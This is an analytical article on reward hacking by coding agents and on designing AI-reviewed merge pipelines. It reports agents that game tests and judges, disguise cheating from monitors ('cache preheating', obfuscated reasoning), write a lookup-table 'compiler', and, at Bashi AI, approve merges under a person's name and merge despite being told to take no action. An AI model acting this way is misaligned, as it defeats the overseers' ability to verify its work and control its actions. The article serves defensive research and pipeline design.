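Without a safeguard, training on the judge's rewards almost destroyed the larger model's ability to solve the problems. In the unregularised runs, answers full of brackets and invented HTML tags fooled the judge. Gradient regularisation prevented most of the damage, but both models still did better with an exact check and no safeguard than with the judge and the best safeguard.

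The method could also make matters worse if a judge's mistake is flat, meaning that many similar answers get the same undeserved reward. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but didn't see it in their experiments. I expect flat mistakes to be common in code review, since a reviewer that accepts any path check would approve the faulty one however the agent wrote it.

*Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports that gradient regularisation lowered accuracy on code in another group's testbed for cheating.

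### Finding the judge's flaws before the policy does

A developer can also look for a judge's flaws before training starts, using a method from Lyu and colleagues. They used it to predict which trick a policy would exploit first, based on each trick's exposure. They submitted each known trick to the judge on 471 problems to see how often it passed. They also sampled 4,000 answers from the starting policy, about 5% as many as a training run produces, to see how often each trick appeared.

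To test the audit, they recorded predictions for four runs in which they blocked one trick. Three were right, while ranking the tricks by the judge's false-positive rate alone got none right. In the run they got wrong, the judge accepted the predicted trick 30% of the time, but it also accepted 26% of the policy's ordinary answers, so using the trick barely improved the chance of acceptance.

Blocking the trick a policy used most delayed exploitation only briefly, so the audit is probably more useful for choosing a judge than for patching one. Qwen3.6-35B accepted a lone "{" on 85% of the problems, while the newer Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the 14 tricks on at most 1.5%. But an audit like this covers only the flaws on its list. For code, a team could build the list from past vulnerabilities, though it would include the faulty path check only if someone had already recognised the problem.

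In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) search for rubric flaws that nobody has listed. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion in a rubric but fails at the task, and a separate judge confirms the defect. Another model then revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

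The revised rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in a single pass and 74.0% for the best competing method. The gain over single-pass rubrics was smaller on the two sets of coding questions, at about three percentage points each. Policies trained on the revised rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. But the attacker, the repairer and the reviewer all used the same model, so a flaw that this model can't detect would probably remain after every round.

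### Updating the judge along with the policy

A fixed judge also becomes less informative as the policy improves, because more attempts get the same score. In *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), a generator model reads each group of answers and writes new weighted yes-or-no criteria meant to tell those answers apart. A fixed verifier model then applies the criteria. Training alternates between improving the generator and the policy.

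The generator earns reward in two ways. The first depends on how well a criterion divides the group. If a share *v* of the answers meets it, the reward is

v(1 − v)

This reward is 0.25 when half the answers pass and zero when all or none do. By itself, it would also reward criteria that favour the worse answers, because swapping every yes and no doesn't change the result. The generator therefore gets a second reward when its scores put a separate set of answers in the same order as a known ranking.

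An 8-billion-parameter version gave better training results than a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Tencent now uses a model trained this way to answer all AI queries in WeChat Search, where it increased searches and time spent. These increases don't show that the answers were more accurate.

Under this formula, the approach would miss a bug that appears in every attempt at a coding task. If all eight attempts at the upload fix contain the faulty path check, a criterion about neighbouring folders has *v* = 0 and gives the generator no reward, so training doesn't encourage the generator to write one. And since the verifier never changes, the policy can still learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes.

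Other systems differ mainly in when they revise the criteria. *EvoRubrics* (2026) revises them at every training step, while *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) does so only when scores no longer distinguish between answers. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria in response to the policy's errors but keeps the original requirements, which should limit how far the standard drifts. Drift is a serious risk for a merge reviewer because the reviewer could adapt to the habits of the team's agent.

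### Replacing opinions with tests

Exact checks leave a policy less room to exploit a judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses them for every criterion that allows it. For the remaining criteria, it gives the judge only the context it needs. For code, the obvious exact check is a test, but tests can also be wrong.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often a model could write patches that passed a task's tests without solving the problem. An attempt counted as a success if the patch passed the tests but behaved differently from the official fix, so some successes may be valid alternative solutions. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 11 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The newer Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on about 58%, or 32% when it couldn't see part of the official fix.

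Rajan then had Sonnet 4 write new tests to block the bad patches. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 rejected the official fix. The ones he examined had ordinary bugs, such as a wrong import path or an assertion that contradicted the function's documentation. An LLM judge was little help in sorting good tests from bad. Its verdict that a test blocked a bad patch was correct in 31 of the 61 cases that could be checked by running the code. In one run it marked 7 of 8 tasks as fixed, but only one was.

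Weak tests also affect real training data. Rajan examined 873 solutions that had passed their tests and helped train an open coding agent. An AI reviewer judged 60 of them (6.9%) wrong, including one that left a login service no longer requiring HTTPS or checking signatures. No person checked these judgments. Counting every solution that either this reviewer or a second model judged wrong would raise the figure to 10.5%.

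*AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds security tests and guards against bad ones by running each test on both vulnerable and fixed code. It starts from a security fix in a real project's history, removes the affected feature, and writes a request to rebuild it that doesn't mention security. A model then identifies an effect that an attacker must never achieve, lists different ways to attempt it, and writes a test for each. The system keeps the tests only if at least one fails on the old vulnerable code and passes on the fixed code, with no errors in either run.

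The tests check whether the attack works, not how the code prevents it. For the upload example, they would request files outside the folder in several ways and confirm that none was returned. Human-written tests often require a detail of the original fix, such as a particular error, so other safe solutions fail.

The result is 679 tasks from 344 projects, covering 177 types of weakness. Wang, Zhao and colleagues compared the tests with human-written ones on 2,450 working solutions from coding agents. Both sets rejected about 98% of the vulnerable solutions, but AuraForge's tests wrongly rejected 2.8% of the secure ones, compared with 16.7% for the human-written tests. The comparison treats a solution as secure if it passes both sets of tests, so it can't count flaws that both miss.

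The researchers used the tests to select good solutions and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on them. On 186 Python tasks, the number it solved both correctly and securely rose from 4 to 11. Fine-tuning on solutions chosen with human-written tests raised it to 9, but those solutions came from fewer tasks, so the quality of the tests may not explain the difference. Much larger models also write working code that is insecure. GPT-5.6 Sol produced working code on 84% of these tasks but secure working code on only 21.5%.

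Nobody has yet reported using AuraForge's tests as rewards in reinforcement learning, which Wang, Zhao and colleagues leave to future work. A policy trained on those rewards might find attacks the tests don't cover. The method also needs a known fix to check its tests against, which training tasks can provide but a new pull request can't.

### Why punishing cheating can teach hiding

Developers can also keep an imperfect reward and subtract points when a monitor detects cheating. Suppose a passing solution earns 1 point, or nothing if the monitor flags it, and an honest attempt at a hard task succeeds 30% of the time, for an average of 0.3. If the monitor catches 90% of blatant cheats, they average only 0.1. But if it catches only 40% of cheats that come with a reassuring comment, those average 0.6. Training then favours disguised cheating over honest work, and the monitor becomes less useful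 for detecting cheating.

In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), an early study from OpenAI, Bowen Baker and colleagues penalised agents when a monitor found signs of cheating in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. With too much of this pressure, the agents still cheated often but stopped revealing it in their reasoning. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", giving up the benefits of training on the reasoning so that it stays informative.

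Penalising only a model's final output may still lead it to obscure its reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* gives two reasons. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may start to produce safe-looking reasoning too. And because safe-looking reasoning tends to precede safe-looking outputs, rewarding the outputs also reinforces the reasoning. Rohin Shah pointed out that an early version, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)* (lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues, 2025), used a single task, a hack that needed little reasoning and a reward designed to cause the problem.

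*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied a setting closer to code review. Qwen3-4B wrote programs without visible reasoning and could cheat by replacing the function that ran its tests. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, judged whether each program cheated. Most of the ten runs that used these judgments to penalize cheating still ended in cheating.

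With the monitor, 29% of the cheating programs were followed by a block of explanation, up from 5% without it, and 21% printed labelled test results, also up from 5%. Each feature was weakly correlated with the judge missing the cheating, so neither explains many of the misses by itself.

A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it worked. Simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time and made random mistakes did as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because their mistakes had no pattern for the policy to learn. Stronger penalties suppressed more cheating but also more often led the policy to learn evasion. Adding easier problems reduced cheating, which fits the example above, since honest work then earns more reward.

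Penalties for cheating can work when rewording can't fool the detector. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model could cheat only by editing certain files, so a simple file comparison caught every case. Penalising those edits suppressed cheating while the model kept getting better at the real task. In *hacktrace* (2026), a penalty from one detector left no cheating after long training, while a penalty from another left cheating in 51% of attempts. The model also evaded a detector based on word frequencies. An AI reviewer that reads comments and descriptions is more like the detectors that failed.

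### Repairing the environment instead

Lu and colleagues, a team at Tencent, avoid the incentive to hide by leaving the reward for a cheating attempt unchanged and fixing the weakness it used. Their method runs alongside ordinary GRPO training:

1. The current tests score every attempt, and a successful cheat keeps its reward.
2. A program looks for evidence of cheating in what the code does, such as changing the tests or reading stored answers.
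3. When it finds some, a repair model proposes a change to the environment, such as locking the test files.
4. The system accepts the change only if the task and its existing tests are intact, the cheat now fails, and known good solutions still pass.
5. Later attempts use the repaired environment, and the system copies the repair to similar projects.

Comments and explanations affect neither the reward nor the detection, so the agent gains nothing by using them to disguise a cheat. The checks in step 4 also protect correct solutions that the program flags by mistake. A repair would have to make the flagged solution fail while equivalent solutions passed, and the system rejected the proposed repairs in all 448 such cases.

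Lu and colleagues compared this with other defences on 256 small software projects. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on a mixture of honest and cheating solutions, so that it could already cheat. The last two columns cover 120 new tasks whose weaknesses were left unfixed.

| Defence | Cheating during training | Cheating on new tasks | New tasks solved honestly within eight tries |
|---|---|---|---|
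| None | 36.9% | 83.0% | 21.7% |
| Penalty from a model that reads reasoning and code | 39.6% | 86.9% | 24.2% |
| Penalty from a model that reads only code | 0.25% | 0% | 39.2% |
| Penalty from checks on what the code does | 0.14% | 0% | 38.3% |
| Ignoring suspected cheats | 0.23% | 0.1% | 40.0% |
| Repairing the environment | 0.06% | 0% | 46.7% |

The second row shows the hiding problem. The agent began to describe reading the stored answers as "cache preheating", and the monitor's detection rate fell below 1%. This didn't work on the model that read only code, with comments removed, but that model penalised about 86 honest solutions for every real cheat it caught. That probably explains why the agent solved fewer new tasks.

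So penalties didn't always teach hiding here, and repair beat the better penalties on ability, not honesty, by nine or ten tasks out of 120. Each defence seems to have had only one training run, so some of the gap could be chance.

Repair also works much better when done early. When the researchers applied it to an agent that was already cheating in 88% of its training attempts, the agent stopped cheating in training within two steps. But it still cheated 86% of the time on new tasks with weaknesses it could exploit, so it had apparently stopped only where cheating no longer worked.

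Most of these cheats interfered with the tests, unlike the faulty path check. A smaller experiment, closer to that case, used 32 tasks whose only weakness was that they had just two or three tests each. The system ran passing solutions on new inputs, and when their outputs differed, it used a reference solution to write another test. Cheating fell from 22.3% to 2.1%. For the upload fix, a request for "../uploads-private/keys.txt" would expose the faulty check if another attempt had a correct one. If every attempt had the same fault, their outputs would agree, so the system would not add a test, and the task description might not mention neighbouring folders.

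Nobody appears to have tried this method with rewards from an AI reviewer. A developer could leave the reward for a mistaken approval in place, write a test for the flaw the reviewer missed, and require later attempts to pass it. That would remove the incentive to disguise the flaw, but something other than the reviewer would have to find it first.

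## Merge pipelines that are harder to game

A team that buys a coding agent can't change the agent's training, but it can change the checks between the agent's first edit and the merge. Anthropic, Meta and the PyTorch project have each described a pipeline in which an AI reviewer can clear some changes without a second person reading them.

### Three pipelines in use

Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code. Wang says the checks on each change start before the pull request exists. Claude runs the tests, the build and a linter (a program that flags suspicious code), and a second agent reviews the diff in a fresh context, where self-attribution bias should have little effect.

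The pull request must then pass CI and two AI reviews. In the first, several agents look for bugs in parallel, other agents vote on whether each reported bug is real, and the pipeline ranks the remaining reports by severity. The second review covers only security. An open finding from either review blocks the merge. Using several agents to look for bugs should reduce the number missed, and the vote removes false alarms, but it also discards a real bug if most of the voters don't recognise it.

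A classifier decides whether the change needs approval from two people, one person or nobody, but changes to some parts of the codebase always need a person's approval. A merge queue then reruns the checks with the change applied to the latest main branch. After the merge, Anthropic's staff use the new code first, behind a flag that can switch it off quickly. The public then gets it in stages.

The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one human involved, who can be the author. In many cases, then, the only human may be the person who asked for the change, and models do all the independent checking.

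Meta's RADAR starts from the opposite end, by picking out changes that look too safe to need a person. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe how it treats code from Meta's own coding agent. The agent works from runbooks, which are stored prompts for one kind of job, such as removing dead code. Each change must pass three tests:

1. Fixed rules send some changes straight to a person. These include changes to open-source code, to code that falls under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act (a US law on financial reporting) and to code that needs extra reviews. The runbook must also have caused no production incidents in the past 60 days, and few reverts or human rejections.
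2. A machine-learned risk score estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. A runbook with a strong record needs a score among the safest 50% of changes, and other sources need one among the safest 20%.
3. An LLM reviewer sorts every part of the change into safe categories, such as formatting or added tests, or risk signals, such as a likely bug or security hole. It approves only if it finds no risk signal and rates its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher.

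A change that fails any test goes to a person. If a change passes all three tests, it waits for a set delay, during which a person can still reject it. A daily cap also limits how many changes each runbook can merge. Scripted rewrites that use no language model skip review of individual changes because people have already approved the script. For code that people write, the default limit is the safest 5% of changes.

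Adding defensive code is one of the safe categories, and the faulty path check looks like defensive code. RADAR would stop it only if the risk score was too high or the LLM reviewer spotted the mistake.

GreenLight is an open-source version of RADAR for PyTorch, a machine-learning library. In May, PyTorch (2026) did not accept unreviewed AI-generated code in its main repository. InfoQ reports that by November, an AI reviewer could approve pull requests from the project's own maintainers. PyTorch's plan limited this to maintainers who could already approve changes to the files in question, so the AI reviewer gives a second opinion and nobody gains authority over new parts of the code. Pull requests from outsiders still need a person's approval. The limit relies on each maintainer's account belonging to a person, which is no longer a safe assumption.

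### What the published results measure

According to Wang, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code's codebase more than doubled from June to September 2026, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. That is encouraging, since the share would probably have risen if the pipeline had stopped checking changes. But if merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would still have reverted 20% more changes in total.

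The share can also fall for reasons unrelated to the quality of the code. The team can respond to a problem by switching off a flag or making a further change, and neither may count as a revert. Wang's account also appeared in mid-October, when problems with September's changes had had only a few weeks to emerge.

A more serious problem for security is that nobody reverts a change until someone notices a fault. The faulty path check works for ordinary users, so it could count as a success for a year before an attacker requested a file from `/srv/uploads-private`. An agent that learned to write dormant flaws instead of obvious bugs would lower the revert rate while making the code less secure.

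RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them by the time of the paper. Its changes were reverted a third as often as other changes at Meta and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. Incidents are a better measure of harm than reverts, but RADAR selects the changes least likely to cause them. In an example from Adams and colleagues, a risk score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. A flagged change would then be 13.5 times as likely as an unflagged one to cause an incident, even before any review, so this selection could account for much of the difference.

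A better test would focus on changes near the threshold. Meta relaxed its limit from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, and the overall rates remained low. But Adams and colleagues don't report separate rates for the changes that the old limit would have excluded, and they say the comparison isn't a causal estimate.

In *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, Treude and Baltes (2026) examined 50 documents in which companies, maintainers and developers discussed changes to the pull request process. Fourteen described sorting reviews by risk, but none of the measurements in the documents tested whether this or any other proposal improved review. The case for most of the design choices below therefore rests on experiments outside real pipelines or on arithmetic.

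### What the reviewer should see

A merge pipeline can show the reviewer the coding agent's working record as well as the diff. In the study by Luo and colleagues, the full record helped only slightly, raising the share of expected comments that the reviewer made in only four of six combinations of coding agent and review tool. Showing the reviewer just the agent's messages worked better. The reviewer then made 29.0% of the expected comments, nearly as many as when it worked from specific questions drawn from the record, and used fewer tokens.

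The messages are also the part of the record that an agent can most easily use to persuade a reviewer. Nothing in the study rewarded agents for getting past the reviewer, and the agent that changed cattrs stated the assumption that proved false. If developers trained agents on verdicts that relied on such statements, the agents would probably learn to omit them, much as OpenAI's agents stopped mentioning their cheating when a monitor penalised it. A team can use the messages to find things to check, but it should keep verdicts that rely on them out of the agent's training. Commands and their output are harder to fake, so a reviewer can compare what the agent said it tested with what it ran.

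Reviewers in Hu and colleagues' experiments accepted more cheating when they knew that the tests had passed, although a failed test is useful evidence. Hiding only the passes wouldn't work, because a reviewer that normally sees failures can infer a pass when it sees none. Instead, the pipeline could collect the reviewer's verdict before showing it any results, and then let the results change an approval to a rejection but never the reverse. This would add a step, and the reviewer would sometimes spend time on a fault that a test had already found. Nobody seems to have measured whether it helps.

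### Tests the agent never sees

Passing the visible tests can say very little about whether the code works. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large tasks, ranging from a parser for a common data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could run a set of visible tests, each of which covered one feature. The hidden tests combined the features as a real user would, without adding any requirements. For a database, the visible tests checked joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test did both in one query. The researchers measured

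gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. More rounds of improvement did not reliably close the gap, and in some set-ups they widened it. The gap also tended to be larger on bigger projects. Its 90th percentile, which reflects the worst runs, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

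In the most blatant case, an agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a lookup table of the test inputs. Other failures were less deliberate, such as features that each worked alone but didn't share data properly. SpecBench counts the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too strong to me. An agent that tried to connect the features and failed would produce the same gap, and weaker models had larger gaps, as you would expect if many of the failures were honest mistakes. The tasks also involved building whole systems, so the gap should be smaller for an ordinary pull request.

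Hidden tests are useful even when a team doesn't know the agent's motives. The team can keep some tests outside the repository, where the agent can't read them. For the upload code, these tests might request files through a neighbouring folder, a link that points outside the uploads folder, and an unusually encoded name.

Someone has to write these tests, and that is hardest for a new feature. The tests also become less effective as the agent gets feedback from them. If the agent learns which request got through, it can block only that request, and even a bare "failed" gives it some information if it can try many times. It is safer to send the failure to a person, who explains the requirement to the agent in general terms and replaces the test.

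### Different reviewers and fewer retries

A reviewer from a different model family is less likely to share the author's blind spots, although the gain in GitHub's test was modest. To get the full benefit, a team must let each reviewer block a merge alone, but this also increases false alarms. If two reviewers each independently reject 10% of correct changes, together they reject 19%.

Limiting retries could matter more. In an earlier example, a reviewer approved 10% of unsafe changes at first and 50% after the agent made cosmetic edits. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 changes are unsafe and the agent never fixes them, while the reviewer approves 90% of safe changes each time. The table shows what happens when a change goes to a person after a set number of rejections.

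| Rejections before a person takes over | Unsafe changes the AI reviewer approves | Changes the person must read | Unsafe share of those |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 180 | 50% |
| 2 | 55 | 54 | 83% |
| 5 | 94 | 6 | Nearly all |

Allowing one retry cuts the person's reading by 70% but lets through more than five times as many unsafe changes. That might be acceptable for the text on a settings page, but not for code that handles passwords. If the agent actually repaired its rejected changes, more of the resubmitted ones would be safe, and the tradeoff would be better.

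The limit should apply to the task rather than the pull request, because otherwise an agent could close a rejected pull request and open another with the same code. Earlier findings should also carry over, because a new reviewer might miss a flaw that the last one found but can check whether a specific finding still holds.

### Random audits and longer memories

A benchmark tests a reviewer on past code. To learn what the reviewer lets through now, a team can pick approved changes at random and have a person examine them closely. The sample has to be random because auditing only the changes that a classifier marks as risky would miss flaws in the code it marks as safe.

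Finding rare flaws through audits takes a lot of time. If 1% of approved changes are unsafe and the auditor never misses one, a sample of 50 has a 39% chance of including an unsafe change. The team would need about 300 audits for a 95% chance of finding one, or about 600 if the auditor spots half of the flaws. At half an hour each, 600 audits would take 300 hours. Most teams would have to audit a larger share of changes to sensitive code and accept a rougher estimate for the rest.

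The auditor should do more than read the diff. Two engineers at the startup Bashi AI told Manji (*Who Approved This?*, 2026) that their reviews were most useful when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data or boundary values. They found little value in reading the diff alone or repeating what CI had already shown. This is only two people's experience, but testing boundary values is how someone would find the fault in the path check.

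RADAR also uses what happens after the merge. A runbook that causes an incident can no longer merge changes without human review, however highly the LLM reviewer rates its code. This is a good rule because it depends on events outside the reviewer's judgment. But it covers only the past 60 days, so a flaw discovered on day 90 might not affect the runbook's record, and the busiest runbooks can merge up to 2,000 changes a day.

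A team can store the reviewer's version, its findings and the test results with every merge. If a vulnerability turns up later, the team can trace it to the pull request that introduced it, as Airbnb did, and search for similar code that the same reviewer approved. This is slow and won't produce many cases, but it can reveal flaws that every check before the merge missed.

### Whose approval it is

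All of these measures depend on the team knowing who approved a change. Bashi AI has three engineers and was preparing for an outside audit of its security controls. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions at once through his own GitHub account, which could also approve changes, merge them and edit the merge rules. Of 263 merges, 71 rested only on approvals that an agent had submitted under his name, and nobody can now tell which of those decisions were his.

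The 263 merges went into the main branch between 3 and 16 October 2026, and every one had a passing test run and an approval from an account other than the author's. In 57 of the 71 merges that an agent had approved, there were also signs that another agent had helped write the code, but GitHub showed two people as the author and approver. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 had reached production.

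The agents could also change the requirements for merging. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the rule ten seconds later. Under an emergency procedure that followed, other scripts turned off enforcement while individual pull requests were merged. On 1 October, a merge script misread the test status and merged four pull requests without a passing test run. The team's log recorded them as passing.

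On 14 October, an agent merged seven pull requests into one another in 58 seconds, before tests had started on the updated code for six of them. This broke no rule, because the gate protected only the main and production branches. The combined change got a new approval and passed its tests before it reached the main branch. But GitHub's history attributes all seven merges to Manji.

Written instructions were a weak defence. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests anyway. The team later wrote 45 standing corrections for its agents, but technical controls fully enforced only three of them. In another case, an engineer approved two pull requests on the condition that someone first fix a misleading figure. GitHub counted both as ordinary approvals, and Manji's account merged them without the fix.

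Manji points out that shared accounts and badly written scripts caused such failures long before coding agents, which mainly made them more frequent. His remedies are mostly simple. Each agent gets its own account, and no agent can edit the merge rules. GitHub lets any account that can open pull requests also submit reviews, so he suggests listing only people as code owners and requiring one of them to approve. He also suggests that reviewers put any conditions in a request for changes, which blocks the merge.

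These rules bring back some of the human work that AI approval was supposed to save. A team can still let an AI reviewer approve low-risk files if the approval appears under the AI reviewer's own name. Anthropic's Claude Ship, for example, takes its approval rules from a policy file, according to KBY Technologies' *Claude Ship*. Anyone who can edit such a file can widen what the agents may approve, so a person should always have to approve changes to it.

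### The case for ending human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents should replace human inspection for most changes. Developers at large companies spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, and a pull request often waits more than a day for a response. Studies found that human reviewers mostly comment on style and small improvements and seldom catch deep logic errors. An agent can read the whole repository, run the tests and give the same attention to every change.

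He thinks it is a dead end to have agents write code that people must review. The review queue grows with the agents' output, and tired reviewers approve whatever looks right and passes its tests. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which the law requires a responsible person.

Much of this is convincing. The LeadDev survey and the Datadog test both point to weaknesses in human review. Requiring a person to glance at every diff probably adds little safety.

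Monperrus also answers the main objections, but his answers work less well once the coding agent adapts to the reviewer. To reduce missed defects, he proposes requiring several independent agents to all agree before a merge. For example, two reviewers might each always miss three of ten equally common types of flaw, with one type missed by both. Requiring both to approve would cut the false approval rate from 30% to 10%. But if the coding agent comes to write mostly the type that both miss, the rate would approach 100%.

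He also wants reviewers to say when they are unsure, so a person can step in. But agents under pressure to get approval tend to produce flaws that reviewers confidently accept, and the person would never see those. He recommends specialist security models for blind spots that the author and reviewer share. These should leave fewer blind spots to exploit, but an agent can still adapt to the ones that remain. He acknowledges that nobody has a complete defence against instructions hidden in the code under review.

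He lists determinism as an advantage of agents' reviews, meaning that the same code always gets the same verdict. In practice their verdicts vary from run to run, and determinism could even be a weakness, because an agent learns a reviewer's consistent mistakes more easily than its random ones.

His evidence comes mainly from agents that fixed known issues and from the quality of their review comments, on code that nobody had optimised to win a reviewer's approval. It supports using agents for routine review, but it doesn't show that the same reviewers would remain reliable after months of reviewing code optimised to win their approval.

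An agent trained on human approvals can learn to exploit human blind spots too, as Composer did with its users' reactions. A human check is most useful when it covers something the models haven't tested and its result isn't used to train the agent.

### One risky change, layer by layer

The upload fix handles files that a stranger can request, so a careful team would put it on the list of changes that always need a person. This is how it might go through a pipeline that combines these measures:

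1. The agent opens the pull request from its own account, which can't merge, edit the merge rules or give an approval that counts. This prevents the confusion over identity at Bashi AI.
2. CI runs the existing tests, using the copies on the main branch, along with the agent's new test. This catches broken code and stops the agent from weakening the old tests. The faulty `startswith` check passes.
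3. A reviewer from another model family reads the task, the diff and the repository in a fresh context, with instructions from the main branch and no test results. This reduces shared blind spots, self-attribution bias and the influence of a passing test. Suppose it misses the flaw anyway.
4. The reviewer then reads the agent's messages and tests what they claim. The agent wrote that the function rejects every path outside the uploads folder. The reviewer requests a file from `/tmp`, and the function rejects it. This step catches false claims, but only if the reviewer thinks of the right test.
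5. The hidden tests include a request for "../uploads-private/keys.txt", which returns the file, so the pipeline blocks the merge. This layer is for code that satisfies only the checks its author can see. If nobody had thought of neighbouring folders, the flaw would still be there when the change reached a person.
6. Because the code is sensitive, the first failure goes to an engineer and not back to the agent. This prevents the agent from retrying until something passes. The engineer tells the agent that the full path must lie inside the folder, and replaces the hidden test with a new one.
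7. The agent submits a corrected check, and every automatic check runs again. A code owner then tries several boundary cases and approves that exact version. This gives the team a chance to catch flaws that all the models miss, and makes a named person responsible for the decision.
8. The company's own staff use the new version first, behind a flag. This should expose problems that appear only in use, such as a check that blocks legitimate files.
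9. The team records that its AI reviewer accepted the faulty check, and searches the codebase for other path checks that use `startswith`. This finds copies of the flaw that the same reviewer may have approved earlier. Random audits continue in case the agent has others that nobody has thought to search for.
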